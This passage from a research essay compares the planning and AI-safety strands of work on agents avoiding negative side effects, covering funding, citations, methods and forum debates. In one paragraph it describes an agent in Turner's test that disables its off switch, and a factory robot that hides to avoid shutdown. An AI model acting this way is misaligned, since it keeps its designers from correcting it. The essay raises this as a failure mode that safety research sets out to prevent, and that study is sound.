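| Saisubramanian and colleagues, overview | Planning | Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada; Canada CIFAR AI Chairs; Microsoft Research |
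| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Existential risk | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Existential risk | Long-Term Future Fund; Center for Human-Compatible AI (as employer); DARPA; National Science Foundation |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Existential risk | No outside funder named; all authors at DeepMind |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, paid Turner through the Centre for Effective Altruism. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported Turner's two co-authors on the SafeLife paper, and the Air Force supported Zhang's group, so both strands received military money.

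Open Philanthropy probably supported both strands as well. Zhang and colleagues thank it by name. Turner and colleagues thank two organisations it funded, the Berkeley centre and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university researchers. Open Philanthropy gave the charity a $705,000 grant for its work with the centre, following earlier support in 2017 and 2019. Some of this money probably reached Turner's project, but the acknowledgements don't establish this because the centre had other sources of income.

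The funder's concerns did not determine how researchers described the problem. The paper partly funded by Open Philanthropy discusses the risk that a robot will leave a door open and let the cat out. Klassen and colleagues, who thank no existential-risk funder, open their paper with the possibility of catastrophic outcomes.

### Career incentives and funders' aims

There is no record of an author in either strand leaving out a citation for the sake of a career or a grant, but the reviews document some of the pressure on authors. All five SafeLife reviewers commented on the work's novelty, and two found it lacking. The second wrote that the paper applied "an existing technique" to an existing environment. Turner was a doctoral student at the time, and a main-track NeurIPS paper matters a lot in machine-learning hiring.

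This suggests that authors had more reason to discuss some papers than others. Turner and colleagues had to explain how their work differed from the first AUP paper because reviewers knew that paper and asked. They had little to gain from a page on querying or slack, since no reviewer had mentioned either and the page would have taken space from the experiments.

To introduce the side-effect problem to planning, Klassen and colleagues had to show that it already existed elsewhere, which meant citing Krakovna's and Turner's methods. They also discussed planning research on related questions, such as "social laws" that stop agents from blocking each other's plans. Researchers who bring a problem into a new field need to cite the field it came from, while researchers in the original field can publish without citing the newcomers. This would produce a lopsided citation pattern even if both groups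 were equally curious about each other's work. The explanation is an inference, and it fits Zhang's group less well because that group started early and cited less.

Funders could have influenced citations by bringing some researchers together and leaving others out. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to build a field. It hoped that the Berkeley centre would make it easier for people interested in AI safety to learn about the subject and discuss it, and that a well-funded centre would establish such work "as part of the larger fields of machine learning and artificial intelligence". The announcement gave no guidance on whom grantees should cite, and the second aim favours contact with outsiders. People around the centre probably came to know each other's work very well, which would raise citation within the existential-risk strand even if nobody avoided planning papers.

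A funder might also prefer applicants who know the literature on catastrophic risk, which would give applicants a reason to cite it. This is plausible for a student who depends on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, but these papers contain no direct evidence of it.

The Michigan group's second paper helps test whether funding and personal connections explain the citations. Zhang, Durfee and Singh wrote both querying papers, so the same connections existed in 2020 as in 2018. If those connections had been the main reason for citing the first paper, Turner's and Krakovna's groups would probably have cited the second too. But they left it out, along with the papers by Saisubramanian's group, which had no known ties to them. This looks more like a failure to update an old reading list than a preference for researchers with the same funders.

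## Examples, vocabulary and assumptions in the papers

Unfamiliar vocabulary explains little of the citation gap, because most planning papers on side effects use the term "side effects" in their titles. Disagreement explains somewhat more. Researchers in both fields gave reasons for not building on each other's methods, although most of those reasons are also objections to the methods they built instead.

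### Vases, carpets and off switches

Both strands mostly use examples from homes and workplaces, with a few disasters:

| Paper | Strand | Task | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Existential risk | Filter spam | The AI shuts down the internet |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | Existential risk | Remove a computer virus | The agent deletes files unnecessarily |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Existential risk | Help in a factory | The robot breaks equipment or injures workers |
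| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Planning | Turn off a switch | The robot dirties a carpet or moves a box of fragile objects |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, overview | Planning | Drive to a destination | The car splashes pedestrians |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | Drive to a factory | Leaked oil blocks the path of wildlife |

Several examples appear in both strands, so readers can't reliably sort the papers into strands by their examples. The user in Zhang's paper tells the robot not to knock over a priceless vase, and Saisubramanian's overview uses a broken vase to illustrate an irreversible side effect. Klassen and colleagues follow the vase immediately with Russell's example of a coffee robot that kills people, a far worse outcome than any in Krakovna's gridworlds.

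Saisubramanian's overview is unusual in drawing on news reports. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house, and one in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian's group set up a public repository of such incidents to help researchers move beyond gridworlds. The existential-risk researchers mostly invented their examples, often to isolate a single bad incentive.

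The clearest example with no counterpart in the planning papers is an agent disabling its off switch. Zhang's robot has to turn off a switch as its task, but in Turner's test the switch turns off the agent. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does and then correct the function. A factory robot that hides to avoid being shut down prevents that correction. Saisubramanian's group also expects people to correct agents after deployment, but its agents are built to accept feedback, and the group worries instead about the cost of withdrawing and retesting a product.

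### Different terms for similar things

The strands have many names for the problem, its causes and the behaviour they want instead:

| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Armstrong and Levinstein | Leaving the world much as it would be if nobody had turned on the AI |
| Conservative agency | Turner and colleagues | Pursuing the given reward while staying able to pursue others |
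| Misspecified reward | Turner and colleagues | A reward that differs from what the designers want |
| Underspecified objective | Klassen and colleagues | A goal that leaves out something people want |
| Incomplete model | Saisubramanian and colleagues | A model that leaves out details unrelated to the task |
| Negative side effect | Saisubramanian and colleagues | An undesired effect that the agent's model leaves out |
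| Negative externality | Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | The harm to others that makes a side effect worth avoiding |

A search for "side effects" would have found most of the planning work, because six of the seven main planning papers have the phrase in their titles, compared with three of the eight main existential-risk papers. Existential-risk researchers could therefore find planning papers more easily than planning researchers could find theirs, but they made less use of the other group's methods.

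Four of the six planning citations missing from the 2020 papers by Turner's and Krakovna's groups are to papers with "negative side effects" in the title. The other two are to Zhang's second paper, whose title mentions safety constraints instead, but whose abstract contains "side-effects" in its first sentence. Zhang and colleagues had already called their topic "the AI safety problem of avoiding negative side-effects" in the slides for their 2018 talk.

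A search for "side effects" would have been less reliable in the other direction, because the term doesn't appear in the abstracts of Armstrong and Levinstein's paper or Turner's 2019 paper. But Zhang and colleagues probably didn't find papers that way, since in 2020 they cited Turner's paper and not Krakovna's, which has the term in its title.

Searching for "side effects" alone mostly returns work on medicine and programming, so researchers would have to add something like "Markov decision process". The phrase's technical meaning can also differ from its everyday one, as noted in a footnote in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. These are small obstacles for people who were writing papers on the subject.

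### A wrong reward or an incomplete model

Turner's group attributes side effects to a wrong reward, and Saisubramanian's group attributes them to an incomplete model. The difference can matter, as it did when self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles. But the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds, which the developers later added. An impact measure would not have helped, since the cars were already doing too little.

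One way to separate the two causes is to suppose that the agent could predict every consequence of its actions. This would solve the problem with the seagulls but not the one with the vase, because a robot that knows the vase will break still has no reason to avoid breaking it.

By this test, the method that Saisubramanian's group developed mostly deals with wrong rewards. Their "model" is a complete MDP, which includes the reward function. The short version of their slack paper leaves the states, actions and transition probabilities unchanged and adds only a learned penalty. The robot that pushes a box over a rug needs to learn that dirt on the rug matters, and the penalty supplies that information. Turner's misspecified reward has the same defect, so the two lines of work agree here despite their different terms.

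The planning papers don't use "incomplete model" consistently either. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes Zhang's querying as a response to incomplete models, but Zhang's agent has a complete model of its environment.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein studied side effects that do come from a faulty model. Planners often save time by ignoring unlikely outcomes. Suppose a robot on a pavement slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats both probabilities as 0, so slowing down has no benefit in its model, and its plan doesn't cover being in the street. If the robot slides, it has to work out a new plan in traffic, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count as the side effect. Their planner considers every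 outcome in states where the estimated chance of reaching a dangerous state is at least 25%, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

They took the term "negative side effects" from Amodei and colleagues but used it for a different problem from the one in the strand's main papers. Relative reachability would not solve this problem, because that method takes the model as given. The shared term could have misled an existential-risk researcher who came across this paper in 2019. The researcher could reasonably have concluded that the Massachusetts group worked on something else, and then overlooked its 2020 papers. There is no evidence that this happened.

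### Catastrophes and lesser harms

Armstrong and Levinstein write about superintelligent AI, while Saisubramanian's journal article deals with side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive". This difference affects which side effects the agent may accept in exchange for doing its task better. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the reward for the task but not the penalty for impact, so no success at the task can make up for a large enough impact.

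Slack limits the loss on the task but not the side effects. If avoiding a disaster would reduce task performance by more than the slack allows, the agent causes the disaster. Saisubramanian's overview therefore calls the method unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. Putting the task first makes sense for milder ones. The journal article gives the example of a user who would accept some dirt on the rug if avoiding it made the robot take ten times as long.

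Views on this trade-off don't follow the division between the strands, however. Amodei and colleagues had suggested that an agent could perform a task either "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" or while avoiding side effects "to the extent possible". Zhang and colleagues chose constraints, which their robot obeys however much it would gain by breaking them. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty for side effects because they found constraints too inflexible for tasks such as making an omelette.

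The strictest rule comes from a planning paper, while an existential-risk paper argues for a compromise. Concern about catastrophe would be a good reason to ignore slack, but not to ignore querying.

### The demand for generality

Krakovna and colleagues called querying and Shah's method promising but "not general in their present form", because both rely on named features of the state. They accepted that such methods can suffice in a narrow set of environments, but expected the methods to need a lot of human input and to scale badly as environments become more complex and diverse.

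This is a fair criticism, and in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* the Toronto planning researchers noted the same limitation of querying. The limitation is a good reason to look for another kind of method, but whether it justifies setting querying aside depends partly on how general the alternative was.

Relative reachability doesn't require a list of features to protect, but its results depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose a state consists of whether a vase is whole and whether a tool is on the table, in the bin, on a high shelf or on a low shelf. At first the robot can reach all eight states. Breaking the vase rules out the four states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 1/2. Throwing the tool away rules out the six states in which it is not in the bin, so the penalty is 3/4.

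The measure penalizes discarding a cheap tool more than breaking the vase, only because the tool has four possible positions and the vase has two possible conditions. If the designer divides the table into ten positions, the penalty for discarding the tool rises to 12/13, while the penalty for breaking the vase stays at 1/2.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states by how much people value them, and said the agent could learn these weights from human feedback. This would solve the problem with the vase, but it would bring back some of the human input that the method was meant to avoid. They also conceded that a better baseline than doing nothing might be hard to define "in a task-independent way", and their experiments relied on a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. By their own standard, relative reachability wasn't general in that form either, and they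 did not claim that it was a complete solution. Lindner and colleagues later described penalizing large changes as only a "coarse approximation" of what people want left undisturbed.

Some existential-risk methods also rely on named features. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their method would penalize the AI if turning it on noticeably changed the probabilities of the variables' values. Unlike Zhang's features, these variables don't have to matter to anyone individually, but they have to be so numerous and diverse that a powerful AI can't take over without disturbing some of them. The method could stop an AI from seizing the Earth's resources and still let it break a vase.

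AUP came closest to meeting the demand, because in SafeLife a neural network supplied the auxiliary reward and nobody had to name the features worth protecting. The designer still had to choose the weight of the penalty and define what counted as doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues also left out the argument that querying is generally safer than an impact measure when applied imperfectly. In large environments, Zhang's agent may have to approximate when choosing its question. A poor approximation leads to a useless question, but the agent remains safe because it still changes nothing without permission. With an impact measure, a poor choice of states or baseline can lead directly to damage. Querying has a comparable weakness only when the features omit something important.

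The demand for generality therefore justified developing impact measures, but it was a weak reason not to compare them with querying. Krakovna and colleagues themselves thought a penalty could be combined with human oversight.

### Turner's objection to constraints

Turner and colleagues objected to querying because "we may not assume we can specify all relevant constraints". But Zhang and colleagues started from the same premise. They wrote that users often lack "the time, patience, or foresight" to say whether the robot may change each feature, and they designed their method for that situation.

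If the user never mentions the carpet, Zhang's robot has to keep off it or ask, so an omission makes the robot slower but not more dangerous. Turner and colleagues correctly described the method as a whitelist, but a whitelist requires designers to specify what the agent may do rather than everything it must avoid. Their objection holds only if the model has no feature for the carpet, and in that case their objection is the same as Krakovna's.

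AUP only partly met Turner's own requirement. Its random rewards protected a crate that nobody had told the agent about, but only because the state included the crate's position.

### Objections from planning researchers

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, the Toronto group explained more fully why hand-built domains had let classical planning researchers overlook underspecified objectives. Someone who writes the model and the goal together usually makes the goal cover everything in the model that matters. If a planner learns its model from data, the person setting the goal may not know which facts the model contains, or how small an object has to be to count as "small" in the model. Untrained users may also expect the planner to have common sense.

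This is plausible for classical planning, though the proposal to formalize Asimov's first law shows that the topic was not entirely new there. It helps explain why existential-risk researchers had so little planning work to cite before 2018, but not why they left out planning papers that did exist. Building domains by hand also doesn't prevent anyone from studying side effects, since Zhang's and Saisubramanian's groups did both.

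Klassen and colleagues chose what to build on by method rather than by research strand. They divided earlier work into methods that ask people for information and methods that don't, and considered the second kind closer to their own. They therefore drew inspiration from Krakovna's and Turner's papers and only briefly mentioned querying and slack, both of which come from planning research.

Saisubramanian's group gave other reasons for rejecting earlier methods, and some of them are wrong. The short version of the slack paper says that Krakovna's and Zhang's methods assume the agent can avoid all side effects. Zhang's does, since its robot stops if it finds no safe plan, but Krakovna's is designed to let an agent break eggs to make an omelette. A table in the group's own overview lists Krakovna's method, relative reachability, as applying whether or not side effects are avoidable, yet the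 2022 journal article repeats the claim for all the earlier methods it discusses.

The journal article also compares methods by four properties, and only the group's own method has all four. One is the ability to handle side effects of different magnitudes. In the table, relative reachability has this property but AUP does not, although Krakovna and colleagues had described both as sensitive to magnitude. The overview also describes relative reachability as hard to use outside gridworlds, but the group ran its own experiments on grids too.

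A better objection is that impact measures leave out people's preferences, so they may penalize changes that people welcome. AUP does this by design, since it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that learns from feedback can distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones if its feedback covers them.

Turner's and Krakovna's groups published no comparable objection to slack in 2020, because they didn't cite it. The nearest thing to one is from 2019, when Krakovna and colleagues doubted whether an agent could learn a general rule for avoiding side effects from human oversight. They left the question open, and the slack experiments offered some evidence on it. After learning on one grid, Saisubramanian's driving agent caused fewer side effects on five others with puddles and pedestrians in different places. This generality is narrow, since every grid used the same features.

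## Forum exchanges, reading groups and talks

The simplest explanation for a missing citation is that the researchers had never heard of the paper. Reference lists alone cannot show whether this is true, because people also hear about work through forum comments, talks and reading groups. Zhang's 2018 paper on querying came up in all three. Some people in AI safety, including Turner, knew about it before the Michigan group presented it at IJCAI in July 2018.

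### The LessWrong exchange

On 16 June 2018, Turner posted *Worrying about the Vase* on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. In it he proposed a method he called whitelisting. The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to what kind of thing each object is. It receives a penalty when these probabilities shift in a way not on a list of permitted changes.

Suppose the agent gives an object an 80% chance of being an intact vase and a 20% chance of being a broken one, and a collision reverses those figures. The penalty is then proportional to the 60 percentage points that moved from "intact" to "broken", unless the list permits that change. The list can permit an agent to mend vases without permitting it to break them.

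Turner tested the method in 100 random gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise in its observations, the whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking anything.

A commenter wrote that Turner's approach seemed closely related to Zhang's recent paper from Singh's lab. The commenter summarized the paper's querying method correctly and asked what advantages Turner's approach had over it. The commenter also suggested an inaction baseline, the comparison with doing nothing that Krakovna's group was using, so at least one person was following both lines of research.

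Turner replied that it was "pretty cool that another group had a whitelisting-ish approach". He credited the Michigan method with guaranteeing that the agent obeys its whitelist, then listed the advantages of his own. He also said he might soon write about clinginess, his word for an agent's tendency to stop other people from changing things. That post appeared on 30 June, so he had probably learned of Zhang's paper within two weeks of publishing his own idea.

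### Turner's points checked against the paper

Turner's list has eight items, and most of them hold up:

| Advantage Turner claimed for whitelisting | Judged against Zhang's paper |
|---|---|
| Works out effects without a complete list of them | Partly right |
| Needs no complete model of the environment | Right, though Turner qualified it |
| Works when outcomes are random | Wrong as stated |
| Reduces clinginess somewhat | Right |
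| Can accept an unknown effect in return for a large reward | Right, but Zhang's group ruled this out on purpose |
| Can act when no perfect outcome is possible | Right |
| Adds little computation | Plausible |
| Works with many learning algorithms | Right, though the difference is smaller than it looks |

On the first item, Turner was right that someone has to define every feature in advance and that the number of features grows quickly. In the worst case, Zhang's algorithm computes a policy for every subset of the relevant features, or more than a million policies for 20 features. But Turner's impression that the user has to specify every effect is a misreading. Whoever builds the model lists the features, and the user answers questions about a few of them. In the paper's example, the algorithm narrows three doors, three boxes and a carpet down to four features worth asking about, and it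 skips 11 of the 16 subsets of those four.

Turner asked how an agent would decide whether a door that is slightly ajar counts as open. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this by suggesting that a user could restrict the values a feature may take, or let the robot open a door as long as it closes the door by the end. Whitelisting has the same difficulty, because someone or something has to sort the world into kinds of object. Turner's experiment didn't test whether an agent could work out the kinds for itself, because it simulated a classifier that gave each object's true kind a confidence of about 0.8.

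The claim about randomness is the clearest error. Zhang's model is an MDP, which allows for chance, and only the worked example is deterministic. The linear program requires the expected number of visits to every forbidden state to be exactly zero, so even a 0.1% chance of nudging a box rules out an action. If every route to the switch carried such a chance, the robot would have no safe plan. That would have been a good objection for Turner to make instead.

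Turner's point about clinginess is better than his short reply makes it look. Zhang's method forbids any state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, no matter who changed it. If a door is a locked feature and a person might open it while the robot is working, the robot must either prevent that or conclude that it has no safe plan. Krakovna's agent showed the same interference when it took the sushi off the conveyor belt, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the problem. Turner claimed only a limited improvement, since his own agents were clingy too.

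Turner conceded that his method needs a reasonably accurate model when it compares the agent's effects with what would have happened anyway. He exaggerated when he wrote that Zhang's agent "would do literally anything to prevent unknown effects". The agent will give up any amount of reward to avoid them, but it can't break one rule to keep another, and it can ask for permission.

Whitelisting works with many learning algorithms because it only subtracts a penalty from the reward. Zhang and colleagues noted that a designer could similarly enforce their constraints by heavily penalizing unsafe states. They also mentioned approximate methods for larger problems, though these methods may not guarantee safety.

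### From awareness to influence

The exchange shows that Turner knew about the querying paper and had thought about it. It is harder to show that the paper influenced him, because that would require something in his later work that he probably would not have written without it. Even a later method that used queries would have been weak evidence, since his original post had already suggested that an agent could ask people to extend its whitelist.

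The commenter had doubted that whitelisting prevents offsetting, as when an agent cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. Turner answered that the underlying problem was clinginess. Cured people go on to break things, so a clingy agent might cure them and then put them in stasis. He thought an inaction baseline would not fully solve this, because the agent would still be penalized for people's reactions to what it does. His next posts dealt with clinginess, and in September he proposed an early form of AUP, which uses neither a whitelist nor queries.

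His objection to querying in the 2019 AUP paper resembles his complaint on the forum about listing every side effect, so that point from his reply seems to have lasted. The comment may also be why he cited Zhang's paper. But his co-author Hadfield-Menell helped organise the 2017 workshop where Singh presented the method, and could have told him about it.

### An argument against near-term work

In the same thread, a commenter called Abram argued explicitly for keeping some side-effect research out of the AI safety literature. He objected to Turner's claim that whitelisting would help with short- and medium-term safety, and thought it would be bad if the field "drifts toward safety for self-driving cars and housecleaning robots". He worried that methods that work for today's robots but fail for very intelligent systems might make people think the problem was solved, and might one day draw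 funding away from existential risk.

Taken literally, this would exclude most planning research, whose standard examples are household robots and cars. Another commenter warned that it could antagonize the many people who would inevitably work on near-term safety. Turner worried that too little overlap between the two communities would insulate near-term researchers from long-term concerns, and said he had weak personal evidence that this was happening.

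Abram later apologised for antagonising a newcomer but did not withdraw the argument. He had also said that he objected only to justifying exploratory work on low-impact agents by its near-term benefits, not to the work itself. The thread shows that at least one person wanted a boundary between the two kinds of research. It is poor evidence that the boundary affected citations, because Abram was criticising Turner, who belonged to the existential-risk strand and cited Zhang's paper the following year.

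### A reading group and a set of slides

A group in Cambridge discussed Zhang's paper before Turner's post appeared. On 30 May 2018, Garriga Alonso led a 90-minute session, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects* (Garriga Alonso, 2018), at the university's engineering department in the Engineering Safe AI series. The session also covered Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, so the group read one paper from each strand. The announcement linked to a copy of Zhang's paper on Singh's university web page, so people could read it before the conference.

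Garriga Alonso considered the querying method reasonably efficient to compute, but noted that it works only in factored MDPs with discrete states, that its demand for human feedback probably scales badly, and that it doesn't cover every kind of side effect. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals were harder to compute and less immediately applicable. The plan was to use both papers as the basis for a discussion of how to improve measures of side effects. This came closer to combining the two strands than any published paper before Lindner's 2021 review, but the announcement doesn't include the discussion's outcome.

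Krakovna lists Zhang's paper under "other approaches" at the very end of her slides *Measuring side effects*, which appear to date from early 2019 and are hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The other two entries are Turner's AUP and Shah's method, so she grouped the planning paper with work from her own strand of research. The slides do not describe any of the three methods.

One of Krakovna's open questions was whether measuring side effects is useful, or whether an agent could learn to avoid them with a human in the loop. Zhang's experiments are relevant to part of that question because they show how much an agent can gain from asking about a few features. The slides don't make this connection, but they list generality as the first property a good measure should have. Krakovna's group found querying inadequate by that standard in its 2019 paper.

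### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah had another opportunity to come across Zhang's paper through the *Alignment Newsletter*, his weekly digest of alignment research. According to the EA Forum's entry on the newsletter, he started it in 2018, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. One issue covers a Minecraft competition and robots that learn to move like animals, so a planning paper on side effects would have fit the newsletter's broad scope.

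Four issues of Shah's newsletter between 18 June and 23 July 2018 linked to Turner's whitelisting post, where a commenter named Zhang's paper. Shah's 2019 paper on side effects does not cite it. He could easily have found Zhang's paper through the post, but the links don't show that he knew about it. He may never have read the comments, and the first link went out only two days after the post, possibly before the comment existed.

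The newsletter's public spreadsheet of summaries may show whether its writers knew of the other planning papers. A summary of Saisubramanian's or Klassen's work would prove that Shah or a contributor had read it. A missing summary would be much weaker evidence that they were unaware of the work, since the newsletter could cover only a fraction of the papers its writers came across.

### Contact from the planning side

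In December 2023 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published the best-preserved talk in the other direction, McIlraith's short *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), on work with Klassen and Alizadeh Alamdari. McIlraith named Krakovna and Turner as people who had studied physical side effects, then introduced epistemic side effects, which are changes in what other agents know or believe that are not specified by the agent's objective.

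Some epistemic side effects are false beliefs. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, another person who plans to have it after dinner still believes it is there. Other side effects leave people ignorant, as when an agent changes a password without telling the account's owner. Even a true belief can do harm. Someone who hears that the mall is open may go there without knowing that it is full of people with a severe illness. McIlraith argued that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can directly observe what another person believes.

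The password example also shows why the earlier impact measures would miss some of these harms. A robot that changes a password and remembers the new one can change it back. Relative reachability, when measured by what the robot itself can do, therefore gives no penalty, just as it gave none for putting a tool on a shelf that only the robot could reach. McIlraith proposed the Toronto group's earlier remedy, an agent that considers how its actions affect other agents' future well-being and ability to act. Turner had described a related gap in 2018, writing that whitelisting would not penalize passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive.

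McIlraith could show a safety audience that the Toronto group knew Krakovna's and Turner's work, but by then most of the researchers best placed to build on McIlraith's own work had moved to other subjects.

The surviving evidence understates contact between the two fields, especially on the planning side. Existential-risk researchers argue on public forums that keep every comment, so even a passing mention of a planning paper survives for years. Planning researchers who discuss a paper in a corridor or by email usually leave no record. These examples therefore do not show that existential-risk researchers knew more about planning work than planning researchers knew about existential-risk work.

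This evidence can also overstate contact, because a search for a paper's title finds the people who mentioned it and not the many who never heard of it. One commenter's knowledge of a paper does not show that the wider community knew it, and the audience may have ignored a reference on a final slide. The examples from 2018 and 2019 all concern Zhang's first paper. They rule out ignorance as the reason Turner's and Krakovna's groups did not build on that paper, but ignorance could still explain why both groups left out the planning papers of 2020.

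## Ideas found twice, found late or carried across

A missing citation does some harm to the author who goes uncredited. It harms research only if someone worked less well because of it. The separation between the two groups could have done this in three ways, which need different evidence:

- Duplicated work: two groups produce the same result separately. The earlier result must have been public, and the later group must not have known about it.
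- A delayed result: an idea from one strand reaches the other later than it could have. The later work must depend on that idea, with nothing else holding it up.
- An improvement never made: nobody tries a combination that would have worked better than what a group used. This is the hardest to prove, because there is no experiment to point to.

In each case, the divide between the two groups must also be the cause. If both groups overlooked a paper, the lack of citations to it is not evidence of a divide.

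### A planning method from 1994

The oldest case comes from classical planning. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could obey Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

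Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint on a condition C. If C is true of some object before the agent starts, then

- dont-disturb(C) requires C to stay true of that object after every action
- restore(C) requires C to be true of it when the plan ends, unless the goal demands otherwise

Neither constraint requires the agent to repair what was already wrong. The agent must obey a dont-disturb constraint even when it conflicts with the user's orders, but it follows a restore constraint only as far as those orders allow.

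Suppose the user writes dont-disturb("the file exists or is on tape") and asks for more disk space. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to the plan, it works out when the action's effects would violate a constraint. Here that happens if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

- Disavow the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. The file still exists, so this fails.
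- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition that the planner can prevent. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too.
- Evade it by making the violation impossible, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

Each check is quick. Its running time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

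For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail because the second phase can't always undo what the first did. In the example of the tool on the table, suppose the constraint is restore("the person can reach the tool"). If the first phase puts the tool on the high shelf, the second moves it to the low one, but if the first phase throws the tool away, the second can't get it back and the planner stops without a plan. Weld and Etzioni saw this problem, but feared that reconsidering the first phase would mean searching every possible plan.

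Klassen and colleagues solved a problem of this kind in 2022 with their simplest method, which changes as few facts as possible. It treats the task and the clean-up as one problem with costs, so the planner can choose a different first step. A STRIPS plan satisfies *restore* for every fact and its negation exactly when it has no side effects in Klassen's sense. Klassen's group added a way to count side effects when some are unavoidable, but the underlying idea had appeared at the same conference, AAAI, 28 years earlier.

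The 1994 paper anticipated later discussions too. It used the omelette example to ask how many eggs an agent may break. It also warned that agents that clean up after other people might undo what those people wanted or tidy up while someone was still working. More than twenty years later, Krakovna's group demonstrated the same kind of interference in an example involving a dish of sushi.

Of eleven side-effect papers in the two strands, only *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the existential-risk strand, cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. It gives their work as an example of specifying every safety constraint explicitly, which it calls "both labor-intensive and brittle". Four of its authors later wrote the relative reachability paper with one other colleague, and that paper does not cite Weld and Etzioni. The two querying papers and Klassen's do not cite the 1994 paper either, although Zhang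 and colleagues cite a 2012 paper that Weld co-wrote on another subject. Zhang and colleagues also cite both *AI Safety Gridworlds* and Amodei and colleagues, who mention the 1994 paper in one sentence near the end.

The earlier paper's age, and the absence of the term "side effects" from its title, are a better explanation for this duplicated work than the divide between the fields. The divide did not cause it, because planning researchers missed a planning paper and had read AI safety papers that pointed to it. The paper was also republished as Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (2009) in a volume on safety in multi-agent systems.

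The order of priorities would have been the most useful idea to borrow. Planning with slack puts the task before side effects, which makes it unsuitable when side effects are dangerous. A designer could have given a few strict constraints priority over the task and handled milder side effects with slack. Zhang's linear program already enforces strict constraints, so both methods were available in planning research by 2020. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), the journal article by Saisubramanian's group, lists constraints on actions among the existing approaches.

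### Whitelists in both strands

Whitelisting is more likely to be an idea that the two fields found independently. Singh presented the Michigan method in December 2017, and Turner posted his own whitelist on LessWrong the following June. His reply to a commenter who pointed out the Michigan paper suggests that he hadn't known about it.

Both methods count any change that nobody has approved as unwanted. Zhang's robot never makes such a change, while Turner's agent is penalized for it but may still make it for a large reward. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb instead permits every change except those someone has listed. A robot with a whitelist is more cautious than necessary when someone forgets an item, but the same mistake makes Weld and Etzioni's agent more dangerous.

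Beyond that principle, the methods have little in common. Zhang's list contains features. In the basic version, permission to change a feature covers every change to it, so a robot that may clean a carpet may also dirty it. Turner's list contains changes in one direction, such as from "broken" to "intact". Each also produced a result the other had not. Zhang's group worked out which questions to ask, and Turner worked out how to penalize changes when the agent is unsure what it is looking at.

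The duplication therefore wasted only some of one student's time, and a forum comment ended it within about two weeks. Reading Zhang's paper earlier would probably not have changed what Turner did next, because he switched from whitelisting to AUP after working on clinginess, which Zhang's paper doesn't discuss.

### Concern for other agents

In the same 2018 thread, Turner wrote that restricting other agents' autonomy is itself a side effect, and that whitelisting did not account for it. In 2019 he discussed other agents' abilities in *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on LessWrong. The Toronto group developed definitions and algorithms for this concern in workshop papers in 2021 and conference papers in 2022. Klassen et al. and Alizadeh Alamdari et al. both credit Turner with discussing it informally.

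This is the clearest case of an idea crossing from the existential-risk strand to the planning strand, though Turner was probably not its only source. Klassen's group says that relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method inspired its work "at a high level", and mentions Turner's posts separately. It also cites planning research on agents that should not block each other. In 2020, McIlraith had co-written a paper about an observer that tries to work out another agent's goal without spoiling any plan that agent might be following. Her group could have developed the idea from this planning research and found Turner's posts afterwards.

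Whichever came first, the Toronto group went well beyond formalizing a blog post by distinguishing between blocking someone's goal and blocking their plan. In the wildlife example, one truck route puts only one of the animals' goals out of reach but blocks two of the three routes they had planned. The animals can still reach the other blocked route's goal by a detour, but they have to plan again. Klassen's group therefore defined a second kind of plan that protects other agents' routes.

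The reinforcement-learning version also made it possible to compare ways of caring about others. In one test, six agents enter a room through different doors, and the first has to leave a doll somewhere for whoever comes next:

| What the first agent considers | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| The average return of all six agents | Near most of them |
| The agent who would be worst off | Where the farthest agent has the shortest trip |
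| Only harm compared with the start | Where it was |
| Its own future | At its own door |

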